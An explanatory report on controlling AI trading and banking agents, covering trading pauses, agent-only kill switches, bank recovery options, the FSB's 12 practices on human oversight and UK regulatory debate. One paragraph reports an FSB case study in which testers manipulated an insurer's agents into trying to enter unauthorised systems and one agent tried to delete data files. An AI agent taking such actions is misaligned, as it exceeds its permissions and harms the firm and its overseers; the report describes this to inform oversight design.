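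Pausing trading in individual shares can itself cause confusion. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 shares and funds. Funds were hard to value while some of the shares they held weren't trading, so traders who would normally have bought underpriced funds stayed away.

Overall, the evidence favours short pauses with widely spaced limits. AI agents could strengthen the magnet effect, because many agents could do the fund's calculation at the same moment and reach the same answer. They could also make pauses less useful. A person may use a 15-minute pause to phone someone and check a rumour, but an agent that hasn't been told to look for a second source may resubmit its order.

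A pause can also stop a bank run if officials use the time well. In March 1933 President Roosevelt closed every US bank for a week. Inspectors decided which banks were sound enough to reopen, and the government in effect guaranteed those banks. Within about two weeks of the reopening, people had brought back more than half of the cash they had hoarded. The closure was hard on anyone who needed money, and it would be harder now that most people pay by card. In the simulated bank runs described earlier, limits on withdrawals gave more time to respond, but nobody used it, and most of the banks failed anyway.

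### A market-wide stop for AI agents

In the same June speech, Breeden asked whether markets need guardrails, such as circuit breakers or kill switches, to limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. She presented this as a question for the Bank's research, including its work on *Project Logos*, not as a proposal.

One kind of trading halt would stop everyone, as current circuit breakers do. It would start when prices fall, so officials would not need to know whether AI was the cause. Another kind would stop only AI agents, so exchanges would have to recognise the agents' orders. EU rules already require orders from trading algorithms to carry a code that identifies the algorithm, but the code doesn't show which AI model, if any, the algorithm uses. Regulators would need to add that information before they could stop all the agents that run on one faulty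 model.

Stopping only the agents could also make a fall in prices worse. Suppose agents want to sell 600 shares and buy 700, while everyone else wants to sell 400 and buy 250. There are 50 more shares for sale than buyers want. Without the agents the excess rises to 150, because they were buying 100 more shares than they were selling. Officials would have to know whether the agents were buying or selling overall, and they would have a few minutes at most to find out.

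### Restoring core services

All these controls can fail, so Breeden also asked whether banks need better ways to recover. If a bank runs out of money, deposit insurance pays its customers. If the bank is large, investors in some of its debt also absorb losses so that it can keep operating. No equivalent exists for a bank whose computers have stopped working. She raised three options, each suited to a different kind of failure.

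A bank could keep a completely separate standby system, since a standby that runs the same software would fail from the same faulty patch. This is expensive because the bank has to maintain a second system that it will rarely use.

A bank could also prepare to rebuild its systems quickly from "bare metal", which means wiping the machines and reinstalling everything. This removes an intruder hidden in the old software. But the bank must then reload its data, and if a false account number has been in its records for ten days, every backup from those days contains it.

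The remaining option is for one bank to take over another's basic functions, as in the "Power Banking" programme that Ukraine launched in 2022. How much this helps depends on how many banks fail together. Suppose ten equal banks each use 80% of their capacity. If two fail, the other eight have just enough room for all of their customers' business. If three fail because they share a supplier, their business needs 2.4 banks' worth of capacity, but the other seven have only 1.4 to spare. If the substitutes provide only basic functions, such as cash and urgent payments, and these need a quarter of the capacity that full service uses, five banks can cover for the other five. Agreeing in advance on a short list of basic functions therefore helps more in a common-cause failure than adding a little capacity at every bank.

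Breeden urged authorities to treat simultaneous disruption at several firms as more likely than before. Recovery plans written for a single firm tend to assume that its suppliers and competitors are working normally.

### What the Financial Stability Board asks of firms

The main international text on these controls is a list of 12 practices from the Financial Stability Board (FSB). The FSB published a draft in June 2026 and the final version on 15 October. The practices are not binding, and the FSB intends firms to choose among them and adapt them to their size and the risks of each use.

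Four of the 12 practices in DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) concern the whole firm. Under these, the board should set the direction for AI, make clear who is responsible, include AI in the firm's normal risk management and keep these arrangements up to date. The other eight concern individual uses of AI and cover risk assessment, the choice of technology, data, explainability, performance, human oversight, cyber security and outside suppliers.

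Human oversight is the most important practice for AI agents. The FSB's June draft proposed limits on what agents may do and human approval for high-risk actions, such as transactions above a threshold (Khaleej Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026)). In the final version, the FSB describes more intensive oversight as critical in higher-risk uses and calls for firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. The Greek outlet Infocom reports that the right amount of oversight depends on the importance and risk of the task, and on how autonomous, complex and explainable the system is. The FSB also added material on documentation, transparency and suppliers.

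A trigger based only on the size of a payment would miss some dangerous actions. In one FSB case study, a large life insurer tested its own agents. The testers could manipulate agents into trying to enter systems they were not authorised to use, and one agent tried to delete data files. No money would have moved in either case, so a firm also needs triggers for deleting records or requesting new access.

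In June the FSB suggested that firms could adapt their personnel controls to agents and treat them as "synthetic employees", but it dropped this idea from the final version. It now tells firms to recognise that "AI agents do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. It also warns that an agent's actions and capabilities can change over time, especially when the agent gets new tools or prompts, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026).

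Treating agents like employees had some merit, because each agent would have had a manager, a list of permissions and a way to be dismissed. But the comparison could also mislead, because an agent may behave differently the day after its model changes. A year of handling small payments well is therefore a weaker reason to give an agent more authority than it usually is for an employee. Agents running on the same model may also all make the same mistake, whereas employees each use their own judgement.

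Most of the 12 practices apply within a single firm. Better Markets, a US group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, told the FSB that the draft's list of risks was comprehensive "at the level of the individual institution" (Better Markets' *Response to Consultation*). The practices on cyber security and suppliers go further, because firms following them would share information about threats and consider how concentrated their suppliers are. Even then, a bank can find a second supplier but can't see how many of its competitors chose the same one. The FSB also said the draft was not developed to deal with the risks of the most advanced AI models, though some practices would help, according to Orrick (2026).

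The practices may still gain some force. The law firm Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption* points out that supervisors could come to use them to judge whether a firm meets its existing legal duties.

### Does the UK need new rules?

In January 2026 the Treasury Committee, the group of MPs that examines the Treasury and the financial regulators, criticised the UK authorities for taking a "wait and see" approach to AI in finance. It asked the Bank of England and the FCA to run stress tests designed for AI, and the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of the year.

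In her reply for the Bank on 1 April, Breeden rejected the description. She pointed to model-risk principles from 2023 that cover AI, supervisors' questions to firms, and the Financial Policy Committee's monitoring. She also wrote that the industry had welcomed the Bank's flexible approach. Firms' approval is weak evidence here, since a bank doesn't pay for most of the harm its agents cause to others.

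The two sides were closer on stress tests than the exchange suggests. Breeden agreed that the tests were valuable and described work to add AI scenarios to the Bank's existing economic, cyber and operational exercises. The Bank's 2027 disruption test will cover advanced AI and how firms affect each other, because many will have to respond to the same event. It won't test what happens when many firms' trading agents sell at the same time. The Bank has so far relied on simulations for that.

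By the end of June, Breeden had moved somewhat closer to the committee's position. She said that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability might be needed. In September, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, who also chairs the FSB, argued that testing should come before regulation. The FCA proposed no new rules when it published its examples of good and poor practice in October.

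China's circuit breaker is good evidence for Bailey's position, because it may have hastened the selling it was meant to stop, and a simulation with traders who anticipated the halt might have revealed the problem. The argument is weaker for controls that are already well understood, since regulators don't need another experiment to learn that a firm should be able to switch its agents off, or that a limit should sit outside the model. Delay would also do more harm if agents spread as quickly as Breeden thinks they could.

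### Critical suppliers and incident reports

The UK has moved furthest on suppliers. The Bank and the FCA published final rules for critical third parties in November 2024, but the Treasury had not designated any when Breeden wrote to the committee in April 2026. In July it designated AWS, Microsoft, Google Cloud and Oracle, meeting the committee's deadline for the big cloud providers. Most of these companies also supply AI models, but specialist developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list. They could be added, because according to Breeden's letter the Treasury can designate an AI provider if its failure would threaten financial stability.

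Designated suppliers must test how well their services withstand disruption, and must report serious incidents to regulators and to the firms that depend on them. These rules are among the few measures aimed directly at common-cause failure. They may make outages rarer or shorter, but they don't reduce the number of firms each outage affects.

The EU has a similar regime under its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. In November 2025 its supervisors designated 19 critical technology suppliers. US bank regulators can examine companies that provide services to banks, but they don't publish a comparable list. The US does more to limit contagion through prices. Its circuit breakers stop trading on all US stock exchanges at once, whereas EU exchanges set their own pauses, mostly for individual securities. These rules predate AI agents and apply to them as they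 do to other software.

An EU firm must report a major technology incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. A US bank must tell its regulator about a serious computer-security incident within 36 hours of determining that it has occurred. Reports filed by these deadlines would come far too late to stop a market cascade that lasts minutes, but soon enough to warn other banks about a corrupted supplier notice or a faulty model that causes losses over several days.

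The FCA's planned reporting of AI failures and near-misses could fill a gap in these rules. EU firms can already voluntarily report serious cyber threats before any harm occurs, but the EU and US rules were written mainly for outages and break-ins. If an agent with valid permissions pays a fraudster because of a false invoice, every system has worked and nobody has broken in, so the bank may not have to report it.
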